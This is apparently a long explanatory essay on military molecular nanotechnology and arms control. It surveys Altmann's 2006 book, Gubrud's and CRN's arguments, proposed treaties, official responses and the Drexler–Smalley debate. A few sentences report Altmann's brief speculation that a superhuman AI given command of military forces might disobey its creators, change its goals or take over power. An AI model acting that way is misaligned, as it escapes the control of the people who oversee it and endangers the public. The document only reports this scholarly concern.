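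Treder was not recommending this, and he defined responsible nanotechnology partly as preventing a monopoly by one nation, one bloc or one multinational corporation. In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, he and Phoenix wrote that even a permanent and "humane" subjugation of the world could count as a terminal catastrophe. They also warned that a badly planned attempt to keep the world safe and unchanging could provoke a backlash, which might be worse because strict controls would have left people with little experience defending themselves against hostile uses of the technology.

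Phoenix gave good reasons for expecting such a regime to be oppressive, but his claim that it would be stable is weaker. Its own officials and soldiers would have access to nanofactories, and Treder had warned in 2005 that the technology could help rival groups carry out coups and start civil wars. The regime would also have to impose its ban on countries that already had nuclear weapons, so it would face the same unsolved problem of retaliation. Umbrello and Baum report that the economist Bryan Caplan thought an oppressive world government unlikely as long as enough others also had molecular manufacturing and could resist it.

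A single power would not necessarily be the only stable arrangement. Phoenix and Treder wrote that if defence turned out to be fairly easy, many independent states could coexist even if some were unreliable. If attack took far fewer resources than defence, governments would be strongly tempted to concentrate power. The case for a single ruler therefore depends on the balance between attack and defence, which Phoenix and Treder called one of the biggest unanswered questions.

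Phoenix had listed several other unknowns in 2006 that would help determine whether striking first would be worthwhile. He did not know whether sensors could detect very small robots, whether armour could stop the new weapons, or whether better design software would give one side an overwhelming advantage. He thought the estimate of the energy needed for construction could be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

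CRN's public summaries were much less tentative. In the conference abstract *Small Machines, Big Choices*, Treder and Phoenix wrote that molecular manufacturing would likely bring global catastrophic risks, and they listed "a fast-moving arms race leading to global war" among the dangers. In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, they said there was a high probability, before 2100, of global war with molecular weapons, domination by governments that had them, or both. They based this on their judgment that these outcomes seemed to follow directly from the technology's military potential, and gave no calculation.

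Phoenix and Treder were more careful in the chapter's next sentence, which is in parentheses. They asked readers to examine the argument for an unstable arms race closely, because governments that wrongly accepted it might launch unnecessary and destructive pre-emptive attacks. By their own reasoning, a leader who believes that a few months' lead is decisive has a motive to attack, whether or not the belief is true.

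## How did Jürgen Altmann's assessment differ?

Jürgen Altmann, a physicist who had worked on disarmament since 1985, started from the research governments were already funding, whereas Phoenix and Treder started from a machine nobody had built and asked what it could do in a war. He surveyed military research on every kind of nanotechnology, from stronger plastics to robots, and judged each likely application by the same criteria. He discussed and rated molecular manufacturing separately. He concluded that ordinary nanotechnology would barely change nuclear weapons but could make war more likely.

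The German Foundation for Peace Research funded Altmann's project from February 2002 to April 2003 and published his 60-page report on it in 2005. Routledge published the full account, *Military Nanotechnology* (Altmann 2006), a year later. He signed the preface in April 2004, so most of the book's evidence dates from 2003 or earlier. He used budget documents, scientific papers and interviews with researchers at German institutes. When he began looking at nanotechnology in 2000 and 2001, he had to work out many of the military uses for himself. By the time he finished, American military programmes had announced work on nearly all of them.

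### Ten criteria for a weapon that does not exist yet

Preventive arms control means assessing a military technology, and limiting it if necessary, before anyone deploys it. The idea comes from the Cold War. The hydrogen bomb, the long-range missile and the missile with several warheads each made the nuclear standoff more dangerous, and the superpowers found it very hard to agree on reductions after deploying them. Altmann's main example of a timely limit was the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

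The method has four steps. Researchers study the technology, then its likely military use, then judge both against a set of criteria, and finally design limits and ways to check that states obey them. Altmann took his ten criteria from a group of German projects that included his own:

- **Treaties and law:** whether the application would endanger arms-control treaties, conflict with the law of war, or be useful for weapons of mass destruction.
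- **Stability:** whether it would destabilise the military situation, start a technological arms race, or spread easily to other countries and groups.
- **People and society:** whether it would endanger people, the environment, social and political life, or services such as water and electricity, mainly in peacetime.

Altmann rated each application on each criterion as a danger, an improvement, neutral or unclear, counting only direct consequences. For example, he rated metal-free guns as a danger to people because criminals could carry them past metal detectors. He rated sensors for checking treaty compliance as an improvement on several criteria.

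The arms-race criterion did little to distinguish between applications. Nearly all of them failed it, because almost anything that makes an army more effective gives its rivals a reason to copy it. Altmann acknowledged this and suggested that a revised criterion might count only exceptionally strong motives. The destabilisation criterion was more selective. It mainly concerned whether an application would make a surprise attack more likely to succeed or give frightened governments a reason to attack first.

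### The American lead in spending

Altmann found that between a quarter and a third of US federal spending on nanotechnology went to military research. In fiscal year 2003, the Department of Defense received $243 million of the National Nanotechnology Initiative's $770 million, more than any other agency.

The true figure may have been higher. Altmann sorted by hand the 313 programmes in a 423-page budget document from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and classed 36 as closely related to nanotechnology. Together they cost about $468 million in 2003, more than four times what the Initiative counted for the agency. He warned that his total was an overestimate, because many of the programmes also paid for other work.

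Altmann estimated that the United States spent four to ten times as much on military nanotechnology as the rest of the world combined. The range is wide because he had no figures for Russia or China, the two countries that mattered most to American planners. Britain and France seemed to devote about a tenth of a percent of their military research budgets to nanotechnology. He guessed that Russia and China spent the same share, which came to $2 million and $1 million a year respectively. Even if both had spent ten times as much, the United States would still have outspent everyone else combined by roughly four to one.

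Altmann concluded that the United States was probably in "a virtual arms race with itself". Other countries could save money by waiting to see which American ideas worked and then copying them. He therefore thought the United States could slow down for a considerable time without facing new technological threats, and use that time to negotiate limits.

This is almost the reverse of Drexler's 2004 warning that the United States was on a path to unilateral disarmament, but the two claims concern different technologies. The American lead was in ordinary nanotechnology, such as coatings and sensors. Even a large lead there would not guarantee a lead in molecular manufacturing, which Drexler said the country was neglecting.

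Altmann also found a case in which a misreading could have fed an arms race. Michael Pillsbury, a China specialist and former Pentagon official, had described an article by a Chinese general, Sun Bailin, as showing how "ant robots" could attack American power grids, airports and military equipment. Altmann read the translation and found that Sun was telling Chinese readers about a 1993 study by RAND, an American institute, which had discussed tiny robots as possible American weapons. Sun had not mentioned attacking the United States. Altmann thought that Chinese secrecy and American worst-case planning could keep producing such errors, each of which would seem to justify more spending.

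### How ordinary nanotechnology could destabilise a crisis

Altmann expected most of the military applications to be ten or more years away. In the book, he gave rough dates for each, including five to ten years for battlefield sensors smaller than a millimetre and five to twenty for uncrewed armed vehicles and very small robots. He thought an ordinary computer would match the raw processing power of a human brain by about 2020, but he left open whether human-like intelligence would follow.

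Altmann expected "no marked change" in nuclear weapons. Nanotechnology might improve the parts that keep a warhead safe, arm it and set it off. Much faster computers might let designers develop new warheads without test explosions, although he hoped that armed forces would still refuse to deploy an untested design. Some writers had predicted fusion bombs weighing only a few kilograms. He considered these hypothetical and wanted them studied separately.

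This forecast covers the weapons themselves, not the balance between nuclear forces. Altmann warned that stability would suffer badly if conventional weapons became able to attack missiles, bombers and their command systems. Small satellites could also destroy the satellites that warn of a nuclear attack. An attacking satellite might follow its target for a long time while appearing to do maintenance. He expected owners to respond by arming their satellites to attack anything that came within about a kilometre.

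Altmann thought sensors and armed robots posed the greatest dangers to stability. Tiny sensors scattered across a battlefield would help an army find targets and strike them quickly. Armed robots facing each other at close range would have very little time to react, so their programmers would be under pressure to let them shoot early. One side's machines might mistake a harmless movement or an accident for an attack and respond, and the other side's machines would then respond in turn.

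Very small robots would make this worse because a government could hide them in a rival's territory in peacetime, beside radars, radio links and command posts, to wait for an order to attack. As with Gubrud's insect-sized saboteurs, a government that found one would struggle to tell whether it was there to spy or to strike. Altmann's version needs only small robots and good computers. Without self-copying factories, a state could hardly make enough robots to fill an ocean or reach every missile, but it might make enough to blind a command system.

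Altmann also expected armed robots to strain the law of war. Soldiers must not attack civilians, or enemies who are surrendering or too badly hurt to fight, and he thought machines would be unable to identify such people for at least a decade. Keeping a human in control would help at first. But as the machines became faster and more numerous, commanders would have reason to avoid the expense of human control and the delay it caused in combat. An enemy could also jam the radio link between the operator and the machine.

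Altmann acknowledged that most of the problems with armed robots had little to do with nanotechnology, which mainly supplied the computing power. His proposals accounted for this by limiting types of weapons and military missions, whatever technology they used.

### Seven areas for limits

Altmann recommended limits in seven areas. The details in this table come from his book.

| Area | Recommended limit | Size threshold |
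|---|---|---|
| Scattered sensors | Ban self-contained sensor systems, military and civilian | Below 3–5 cm |
| New conventional weapons | Ban metal-free small arms, light weapons and ammunition; ban very small missiles; keep and update the treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe | Missiles below 0.2–0.5 m |
| Body manipulation | Ten-year moratorium on implants and other changes with no direct medical purpose | None |
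| Armed autonomous systems | Ban reusable armed vehicles without crews; limit the number of unarmed ones | Above 0.2–0.5 m |
| Very small robots | Ban mobile artificial systems, armed or unarmed, military or civilian, with a few exceptions | Below 0.2–0.5 m |
| Small satellites and launchers | Ban all space weapons; regulate and inspect small satellites and their launchers | None |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Keep both existing conventions, make clear that they cover microscopic artificial agents, and add inspections to the biological one | None |

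The size thresholds are meant to make inspection practical. A ban on powerful computer chips in weapons would require inspectors to open every missile and tank, which no army would accept, but inspectors can measure a robot from the outside. Altmann set the threshold for robots below half a metre because the crewless weapons already in service were more than a metre long, so no state would have to scrap any of them. Inspectors would need microscopes only to look for robots smaller than about a millimetre.

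Altmann applied similar reasoning to armed vehicles. An inspector cannot tell by looking whether a computer or a distant human controls a vehicle, and new software could make a remotely controlled vehicle autonomous. He therefore proposed banning all reusable armed vehicles without crews, however they were controlled. The ban would have required the United States to stop mounting Hellfire missiles on its Predator drones. It would not have covered cruise missiles, which many countries already had, because they are not reusable. If governments refused a ban, he wanted at least a rule that a human must choose the target and decide to fire, although he admitted that nobody could verify compliance in advance.

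The ban on small robots would have burdened civilians the most. Altmann reviewed the likely civilian uses and decided that larger machines or fixed sensors could serve most of them. He allowed exceptions for surgery, inspecting narrow pipes, searching collapsed or dangerous buildings and exploring other planets, but not for toys or hobbyists. The weakness of this approach is that nobody can list a device's uses before people have experimented with it. He accepted this risk because he thought a military ban could not last once small robots were common in civilian life.

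Two of the seven limits would protect nuclear deterrence, although none refers to it. The size limits on sensors and robots have no lower bound, so they would outlaw the sensor swarms that Gubrud expected would find submarines and the tiny machines that might disable missiles in their silos. Inspectors could enforce such limits as long as making the devices required recognisable factories and test sites. Altmann thought verification would become extremely difficult if a single hidden assembler could produce them.

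### A separate verdict on molecular manufacturing

Most earlier writing on military nanotechnology had drawn on molecular nanotechnology. Altmann reviewed this writing, beginning with Drexler and including Gubrud's 1997 paper, and was not convinced by all of it. He called Drexler's active shields a "fairly diffuse" concept. He saw no clear reason why defensive nanomachines should beat offensive ones, and thought the defensive machines might become dangerous themselves.

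Altmann did not know whether assemblers were possible. Mainstream scientists had largely ignored the question, and he knew of no peer-reviewed paper that criticised the basic concept. He therefore applied the precautionary principle, which calls for action against a serious danger before the proof is complete. He would take seriously any idea that did not obviously break the laws of nature, unless someone reliably showed it to be technically impossible. This is a reasonable way to decide what to study, but it does not show how likely the dangers are. He described his discussion as speculative.

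Altmann only partly agreed with Gubrud that a military build-up could be very fast. He thought growth within hours or days was implausible when molecular manufacturing was new, because engineers would still be finding and correcting mistakes, but conceivable once the technology was in wide use. He also expected large weapons to remain in use, because small machines have limited speed and range, and destroying a ship or a bunker would still take tens or hundreds of kilograms of explosive.

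Altmann thought molecular manufacturing could speed up every stage of making a nuclear bomb, from mining uranium to running the reactors that produce plutonium. He wondered whether it might be used to extract uranium from seawater, or to enrich uranium by weighing and sorting individual molecules. Like Gubrud, he thought arsenals might grow to as many as millions of warheads, though over years.

Altmann also adopted Gubrud's four ways of escaping retaliation: tiny robots, ocean sensors, interceptors and deep shelters. He added that an attacker that had found a submarine could disarm it without torpedoes by blocking its missile hatches. Together, he wrote, the four methods might "make victory in nuclear war (seem) achievable". The word "seem" matters because a government that wrongly believed it could win might still attack.

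Altmann then said, without giving reasons, that one could doubt the plausibility of the interceptors and shelters. Without them, an attacker would have to destroy almost all of its opponent's weapons before launch, because it could not protect its people from the rest. He did not estimate whether robots and sensors could do that. He expected nuclear powers to respond by building more warheads, spreading them out and working against their opponent's molecular technology.

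When Altmann applied his criteria, he focused on what governments would fear. A nuclear power that expected tiny robots to get inside its warheads and missiles would have a stronger motive to use those weapons early, which would raise the risk of an unintended nuclear war. His conclusion is more cautious than Gubrud's statement that deterrence would become obsolete, and the evidence supports it better, because fear of a disarming attack can be dangerous even if the attack would fail.

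Altmann called molecular manufacturing the "culmination" of arms races in numbers of weapons. He thought an early start might give a decisive advantage, in theory even world domination, and that the resulting pressure might be great enough to make even allies stop trusting one another. He also expected the technology to spread easily, since one assembler and the right programs could equip a country, and perhaps even an individual.

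Altmann sorted the military uses of molecular nanotechnology into five groups and rated all five as posing a danger of arms races. He rated weapons, superhuman AI, and tiny robots for sensing and communication as dangers to stability, and self-copying production and cyborgs (people merged with machines) as neutral.

The neutral rating for production is surprising, because Gubrud's argument started from self-copying factories. It makes sense under a rule that counts only direct consequences, since building a factory is not itself an attack. But Gubrud had argued that a state whose factories were briefly ahead would be tempted to strike before its rival caught up. Altmann reported this danger under arms races, so his ratings alone don't show the link between building quickly and attacking first.

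Altmann pointed out that artificial intelligence (AI) might reach human ability without assemblers, but he expected the two technologies to speed each other up. Machines with human or greater intelligence could design new weapons by themselves, so a government might face a surprise at any time. He considered superhuman AI a danger to people and to social and political life, as well as to stability.

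Altmann also saw no obvious reason why a superior intelligence given control of one side's forces would keep obeying the commanders who had created it. An enemy might reprogram it or persuade it to change sides, or it might change its own goals or decide to ignore the law of war. He wrote that in peacetime, superhuman intelligences "could take over power". These remarks are scattered through the book, and each is only a sentence or two long. He did not explain how a takeover would happen or estimate its likelihood.

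Altmann proposed no specific limit on molecular manufacturing, because nobody could say what form it would take. He asked first for a scientific study of whether it was feasible and when it might arrive, and then for work on its military uses and on verification. He thought inspectors would need powers as intrusive as those of domestic police and regulators, and that armed forces would resist this because they depend on secrecy.

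Altmann concluded that if containing the new technologies required such inspections, states might eventually have to stop relying on national armies for their security. He hoped for a gradual move towards stronger international law, with courts that could prosecute offenders and an international monopoly on legitimate force. He wanted states to build these shared institutions by agreement, whereas Phoenix had imagined one power suppressing everyone else's technology. Altmann offered no plan for persuading the strongest states to join.

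### Working with Gubrud

Altmann and Gubrud followed their joint 2002 paper with two more in 2004. *Anticipating Military Nanotechnology* appeared in *IEEE Technology and Society Magazine*, and a chapter on military and arms-control aspects appeared in the volume *Discovering the Nanoscale*.

Altmann's book gives some indication of who contributed which ideas to the joint work. He credited Gubrud's 1997 paper with the fifteen-minute doubling time, the ways around nuclear deterrence and the instability that comes from an early lead. The criteria came from the German projects, and the survey of military budgets was Altmann's own work. In the preface, he thanked Gubrud for helpful remarks on parts of the text. The sections on molecular manufacturing largely restate Gubrud's argument, with a few doubts added, so they don't independently support it. The analysis of sensors and robots is better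 evidence that the underlying worry is sound, because Altmann based it on programmes that were already funded.

### What reviewers made of the book

Matthew Sharp of the University of Chicago reviewed Altmann's book *Military Nanotechnology* (2006) in an American Physical Society newsletter. He found it dry but useful as a reference for policymakers, and he praised Altmann for proposing ways to verify each limit. Sharp also wrote that Altmann had largely ignored ethical and legal concerns. This criticism is fair about ethics, since Altmann left the main questions about altering soldiers' bodies to a future public debate. It is less fair about law, because the law of war was one of the ten criteria and a main reason he opposed armed robots.

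Sharp also raised a more basic objection, that it may be impossible to develop the good technologies without the bad. He answered that physicists had won generous funding by promising useful products, so they could not disown the harmful ones.

Mike Treder of CRN reviewed Altmann's book for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. In *Nanotechnology in Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a post on the Foresight Institute's website, Christine quotes him as calling it "deeply researched and carefully worded". Treder thought the facts were "hair-raising enough without embellishment". He wrote that nanotechnology could trigger a new arms race. This matched CRN's message, although much of Altmann's evidence concerned technologies that were not CRN's main subject.

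The same post calls the book's description of molecular nanotechnology "very seriously out of date", without giving details. Advocates had by then largely moved from free-standing assemblers to nanofactories, while Altmann built his account around the assembler. One danger he described, a weapon that copies itself in the open so that one undetected specimen could decide a war, depends on free-standing assemblers. But a nanofactory that can build more nanofactories would still allow a very fast build-up, and it could still produce the small robots and sensors that worried him most.

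## What controls were proposed, and did governments take them up?

Altmann limited his recommendations to weapons whose form he could already foresee, while other writers tried to design controls for molecular manufacturing itself. Gubrud ended *Nanotechnology and International Security* with a plan for mutual monitoring, a ban on space weapons and, eventually, a shared security system. In 2002 the arms-control editor Sean Howard drafted two versions of an "inner space treaty". CRN wanted an international body to oversee the world's nanofactories. Thomas Vandermolen, a US Navy intelligence officer, turned that idea into a strategy for his government in *Molecular Nanotechnology and National Security* (2006).

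With all of the proposals, governments had little reason to act early but might be too late if they waited. Gubrud thought states could set up controls much more easily in peacetime than during an arms race, but he recognized that arms control has no natural supporters except people who fear war, and few people do in peacetime. Howard wrote that by the time the danger was clear, it might be too late to do anything about it. In *CRN Issues Call for Global Administration of MNT* (2003), Treder estimated that an international body might take twenty years to create, and the technology could arrive sooner. Vandermolen thought the technology might be ten years away or fifty. To act in time, governments would have to give up some secrecy and freedom of action for protection against a machine that most scientists ignored, and write the rules before anyone knew what form it would take.

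| Proposal | What inspectors would check | Who would enforce it | What would hold it together in a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gubrud | Mass production of weapons, and weapons in space | Treaty partners, and later a shared security system | Very little, unless states had stopped threatening one another |
| Howard's peaceful-uses treaty | All nanotechnology sites and devices | Other member states | He did not say |
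| Howard's total ban | Any nanotechnology work at all | A new prohibition agency | He did not say |
| CRN and Vandermolen | Nanofactories, and secret attempts to build them | An international organisation | Each state's wish to keep its supply of nanofactories |

### Gubrud's plan to watch for large build-ups

Gubrud knew that many people would dismiss a ban on nanotechnic weapons as unverifiable. He answered that the greatest danger was the sheer mass of weapons, and that states could verify a promise not to build weapons on that scale or the plants for making them. Each state would let its treaty partners place monitoring equipment on its territory.

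This would work best against the largest arsenals, because their power supply would be hard to hide. Monitors could easily miss a smaller arsenal or weapon designs that nobody had built yet.

Gubrud expected the system to be fragile. He wrote that even a threat of violence would probably make states withdraw from a weak control regime. By his figures, a government could expel the monitors and have a vast new arsenal a day later. If factories took days to double, the expulsion would give rivals useful warning, but it would also prompt them to start their own factories.

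Apart from nuclear disarmament, Gubrud most urgently wanted a treaty against placing or testing destructive devices in orbit and against aiming weapons at objects in space from the ground. Governments could see the value of such a treaty without believing in assemblers. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 already banned nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit, but it allowed other weapons. Governments have debated closing that gap for decades without agreement, for reasons that have little to do with nanotechnology. Gubrud also wanted them to settle who owned the resources of the sea and space before anyone could exploit them.

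In the long run, he saw no way to avoid war except an integrated security system, "in effect a single global regime". He worried that a world government could become a tyranny, so he wanted states to agree on common laws and keep their local ones. Such a system might survive a crisis, because states without separate armies could not race to mobilise. He thought states could start with intrusive inspections and joint military arrangements, but he did not explain what would persuade the strongest ones to go further.

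### Howard's two treaties

Howard used "inner space" to mean the world of atoms and molecules. He adapted his proposed treaty on its peaceful uses almost clause by clause from the Outer Space Treaty. His treaty would have required states to develop no nanotechnological weapons, supervise their own companies, pay for any damage their devices caused abroad, and tell the United Nations and the public about their work.

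The wording borrowed from the 1967 treaty works poorly in the article on inspection. The treaty requires states to open their Moon bases to one another after reasonable notice. Such notice would give a laboratory time to remove a small nanofactory, which is much easier to move than a Moon base. Howard recognised that inspectors would have far more sites to visit than in space. He asked how they could protect trade secrets and who would draw the line between defensive and offensive research. He left these questions unanswered and offered the drafts only as sketches to start a debate.

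Withdrawal is also too easy for a technology that moves this fast. A party to the Outer Space Treaty can leave with a year's notice. Howard left out the closing articles of his own treaty, so he did not specify a notice period. Even a month would be long enough for the departing state to prepare and for a rival to panic.

Howard's other draft would ban all engineering at the atomic and molecular scale and preserve that realm as a kind of wilderness. He thought negotiators could not combine the two drafts, because they differ on whether the danger is the technology itself or its misuse. Under a total ban, inspectors would not have to judge a laboratory's intentions. But the ban would have covered disk drives and catalysts already on sale, and Howard acknowledged in a note that the same logic would mean ending nuclear power and nuclear research. He expected the money going into nanotechnology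 to make such a ban impossible.

Howard was encouraged by the example of the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, who called the hydrogen bomb "necessarily an evil thing" in 1949, before anyone had built one. They had the relevant expertise and were advising the US Atomic Energy Commission, but their government feared that the Soviet Union would build the bomb anyway, and the United States tested one three years later.

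### CRN's locked nanofactory

The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN) proposed regulating nanofactories, with much less concern for what they made. CRN's *Safe Utilization of Nanotechnology* argues that a nanofactory could make weapons, but most of its products could not copy themselves or manufacture anything, so regulators could judge each product on its merits.

In Vandermolen's description of the plan, a closely guarded crash programme would build a nanofactory before any competitor did. Its organisers would then distribute restricted nanofactories worldwide, focusing on the poorest regions, and allow no other kind. Each factory would have built-in limits on what it could make and would destroy itself if anyone tried to get at its secret parts. States would have less reason to run their own programmes because they would already have the benefits, and the organisers could use the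 supply of factories as leverage over any state that still did.

Neither Gubrud nor Howard offered governments such an attractive reason to join. Vandermolen also used the technology's appeal to argue against a ban. Bill Joy, a computer scientist who wanted to give up the most dangerous research, had cited the American decision to abandon biological weapons as a model. Vandermolen replied that only certain kinds of organisations want biological weapons, whereas nearly everyone would want a machine that could provide clean water, sturdy houses and electricity. A ban would also leave the countries that obeyed it defenceless against one that did not.

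He wanted the United States to take the lead in creating an international organisation that would develop the nanofactory and run the system. He rejected leaving matters to the market, which he compared to giving every country a nuclear reactor and assuming that none would make a bomb. He also rejected an American monopoly, because he thought it would cause resentment and that a purely American programme might lose to rivals that drew on scientists from many countries. He admitted that the international organisation would be extremely hard to set up and that keeping its work secret would be "horrendously difficult".

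The most dangerous part of the plan is its first step, a crash programme to develop molecular manufacturing before anyone else. Phoenix had argued that no country could risk letting a competitor control the technology. A secret programme would look to outsiders exactly like an attempt to gain that control, even if its organisers meant to share the results. An international programme would be less alarming, but any major power left out would still have a reason to start its own.

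Something similar happened with nuclear energy in 1946, when the United States proposed an international authority to control the most dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the authority was working, and continued its own programme.

The locks would also matter most in a crisis. Vandermolen expected every hacker in the world to attack them, along with some governments. A government that secretly broke the locks could copy unrestricted factories while its neighbours still had restricted ones, giving it the kind of lead everyone feared. The organisation could presumably remove the limits too, so frightened states might fight over who controlled it. As another safeguard, Vandermolen considered adding a special ingredient to the raw material that only the organisation could supply, but he decided this would make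 the material as valuable as oil and defeat the purpose of sharing the technology freely.

### What official bodies did with the idea

The German parliamentarian Lothar Ibrügger discussed molecular manufacturing seriously in a draft report for the NATO Parliamentary Assembly, *The Security Implications of Nanotechnology* (2005). The Assembly consists of legislators from NATO countries and cannot commit their governments. The draft represented only Ibrügger's views until the Assembly's science committee approved it.

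Ibrügger discussed both self-replicating machines and nuclear deterrence. He quoted Altmann's warnings about preventive attacks and world dominance, then cited a RAND writer who expected accurate conventional weapons to make nuclear weapons "irrelevant". He presented Gubrud's statement that deterrence would become obsolete as a stronger version of the RAND writer's claim. But Gubrud meant that peace between equals would be unstable, not that states would need nuclear weapons less.

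Ibrügger did not test either claim but called for further study, particularly of whether molecular nanotechnology was feasible, because the consequences would be "extremely grave" if it was. He also summarised both of Howard's drafts and suggested that governments might consider a separate treaty if progress was as fast as enthusiasts expected.

A year later, Vandermolen wrote that there were already "some rumblings of international support" for controls. His example was a 2001 report for the same Assembly, which Ibrügger had also written, so one interested parliamentarian accounted for much of this apparent support.

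A 2004 study for a committee of Germany's parliament came closest to proposing a specific rule. According to Ibrügger, it found grave security risks unlikely in the near future. But if scientists could not show that self-replicating nanorobots were impossible, the study favoured preventive measures such as banning systems able to copy themselves in the natural environment. Such a ban would have covered free-roaming replicators, but governments could still have had a fast arms race using nanofactories that needed a building, a power supply and prepared chemicals.

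In the United States, the House of Representatives voted for a study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible, what obstacles it faced and how long it might take. The final law, the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003, asked instead about "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules arrange themselves without a machine to place them. The committee preparing the study did hear from CRN in February 2005, according to *Developing Molecular Manufacturing* (Phoenix, 2005). Government money for managing risk went to more immediate problems. The National Academies' *A Matter of Size* (2006) reports federal spending of $38.5 million on the environmental, health and safety effects of nanotechnology and $42.6 million on ethics, law and public communication.

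American officers also wrote about nanotechnology, but Vandermolen was unusual in focusing on molecular nanotechnology. Even he said almost nothing about whether nuclear deterrence would survive it. Two papers from the US Air War College are mainly about ordinary nanotechnology, and both carry a notice that they do not represent official policy.

Jovene (2008), in *Next Generation Nanotechnology Assembly Fabrication Methods*, feared that new ways of making computer chips would spread to other uses, including dangerous ones. The paper opens with a quotation from Drexler, but its subject is self-assembly, and the most vivid threat it describes is a man-made virus. Jovene wanted the Air Force to follow foreign research closely and backed a proposal for an international body that would monitor emerging technologies but have no power to stop the threats it found.

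Hauth's *Nanotechnology* (2010) mentions self-replication only in passing. For the "deterrent opportunities" in the paper's subtitle, Hauth imagined tagging people with invisible particles, so that terrorists would expect to be traced and punished, and equipping American forces with better armour and munitions. These ideas have little to do with the nuclear balance. He also judged that nobody could control the spread of nanotechnology, because the knowledge was already cheap and available worldwide. This is a strong objection to controls on sunscreen and carbon nanotubes, but it applies less to nanofactories, which nobody yet knows how to build.

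In January 2007 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists moved its Doomsday Clock, a symbolic measure of the danger to civilisation, from seven to five minutes to midnight. The Bulletin's *5 minutes to midnight* gives nuclear weapons and climate change as the reasons. The board had also considered nanotechnology, according to BioEd Online's *Doomsday draws two minutes closer*.

The Bulletin's short passage on nanotechnology defined it as manufacturing at the molecular or atomic level, which sounds like Drexler's idea, but then warned of tiny devices for delivering germs and of "highly destructive missiles the size of an insect". The Lifeboat Foundation's *The Bulletin of Atomic Scientists Displays Gaps in Nanotechnology Understanding* objects that chemical explosives hold too little energy to make a missile that small highly destructive, and that the greater danger is the quantity of full-sized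 weapons that self-copying factories could produce. Both criticisms are sound. An insect-sized machine might still sabotage a missile, as Gubrud had suggested, but the Bulletin's passage did not mention that possibility or nuclear deterrence.

Treder (2008), in *Nanotechnology and the Potential for Global Governance*, recalled that people had mostly dismissed CRN's 2003 proposals as "unachievable, ill-advised, or both". He was encouraged by growing calls to regulate existing nanomaterials, and by the idea that other countries might have to step in when a government failed to protect its people, though neither trend involved molecular manufacturing. But he feared that a public backlash against ordinary nanotechnology might make it harder to discuss the advanced kind calmly.

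No arms-control treaty has singled out molecular manufacturing, and no government is known to have adopted a policy for controlling it. The conventions on biological and chemical weapons might cover some of what a nanofactory could make, but they would not limit the factory itself. Howard pointed out that the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva already had a suitable agenda item, "New Types of Weapons of Mass Destruction", which had been there since 1978 but which nobody was using.

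## Have the technical premise and the forecasts held up?

Nobody has built an assembler or a nanofactory, and the earliest dates that advocates gave for one have passed. Governments that ignored molecular manufacturing have therefore not yet been harmed by doing so. But the basic chemistry, which a Nobel laureate once told Drexler belonged to "a pretend world", now works on a tiny scale in the laboratory.

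### Drexler against Smalley

Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for the discovery of fullerenes, hollow cages of carbon atoms. He campaigned for federal nanotechnology research and credited *Engines of Creation* with starting his interest in the field. But in *Scientific American* in 2001, he argued that assemblers could not work, for two reasons. A chemical reaction involves many atoms at once, so a machine would need many tiny fingers to control them, and the fingers would be too fat to fit. The fingers would also be too sticky, because an atom would bond to a finger and stay attached.

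Drexler answered with an open letter. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) presented it with three more letters in the trade magazine *Chemical & Engineering News*.

Drexler argued from both biology and physics. Enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry without fingers, and cells contain molecular machines that build other molecular machines despite constant jostling from heat. When two molecules react, their atoms stay attached to their neighbours, so nothing has to hold each atom separately. A machine that controls where molecules meet also prevents most unwanted reactions, since molecules that never touch cannot react. He calculated that well-chosen reactions could run about a million times a second, as reliably as the switches in a computer. Small size makes the machinery productive, because a moving part a million times smaller can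 repeat its motion a million times as often, which raises a factory's output per kilogram by the same factor.

Smalley responded to the comparison with enzymes by accepting that an enzyme-like tool could do precise chemistry, but he wrote that enzymes work only in water and cannot build anything that is unstable in it. Living things do not make silicon crystals, steel or aluminium, so he did not see how a water-based assembler could build a laser or a computer memory. An assembler that worked without water would, he argued, need chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries".

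Drexler replied that his nanofactories would use conveyors and positioning arms, not enzymes, to bring molecules together. If a reaction gave the wrong product, he said, engineers could change the position, the reacting molecules or the atoms around them, or choose a different product. In the final letter, Smalley agreed that a robot arm pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but he thought it would usually be the wrong one. He had seen no convincing argument that the list of reliable reactions would be anything but "very, very short".

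Smalley's objection about fingers failed because Drexler's designs did not use them. His objection about water was too broad, since cells make minerals such as magnetite and silica in water, as Phoenix noted in his 2003 article for the Federation of American Scientists. The Foresight Institute overstated Smalley's concession about enzymes by presenting it as agreement that assemblers could do precise chemistry. Smalley still concluded that Drexler's assembler could not be built. His serious objection was the one about the short list, which only experiments could answer.

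### What the calculations could establish

Drexler had asked for an independent scientific review. The closest to one was the National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a chapter in its review of the federal nanotechnology programme. Congress had asked only about self-assembly, but the committee also considered complex molecular factories.

The committee found that self-assembly could certainly produce materials and simple devices such as medical sensors. It works less well for complicated products because every extra part adds another chance of a mistake, which simple self-assembly cannot correct.

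A factory that made large objects cheaply would have to make very few errors, work very fast and waste almost no energy. Drexler had published arguments that machines could do all of this. The committee accepted that his arguments used established science, and GiveWell later noted that the committee had identified no specific technical flaws in his calculations. But the committee concluded that nobody could reliably predict the speed, error rate, efficiency or range of reactions that real systems would eventually reach. Showing in a computer model that a structure would be stable also does not show how to build it.

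The committee compared the work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 study of space travel by rocket and to studies of space elevators. Tsiolkovsky turned out to be right, though the first satellite flew 54 years later, while nobody has built a space elevator.

The arms race Gubrud describes depends on the numbers that the committee thought unpredictable. For example, established physics might allow a replication time of fifteen minutes or fifteen days, and these would lead to very different arms races.

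Britain's Royal Society had been more dismissive. According to GiveWell, it said it had found no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible. But GiveWell found that the society's report had only two pages on the subject and cited little beyond the Smalley letters, one paper by Phoenix and Drexler, and the opinion of a Harvard chemist. The society may also have been criticising the older idea of roaming assemblers.

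### What experiments have shown since

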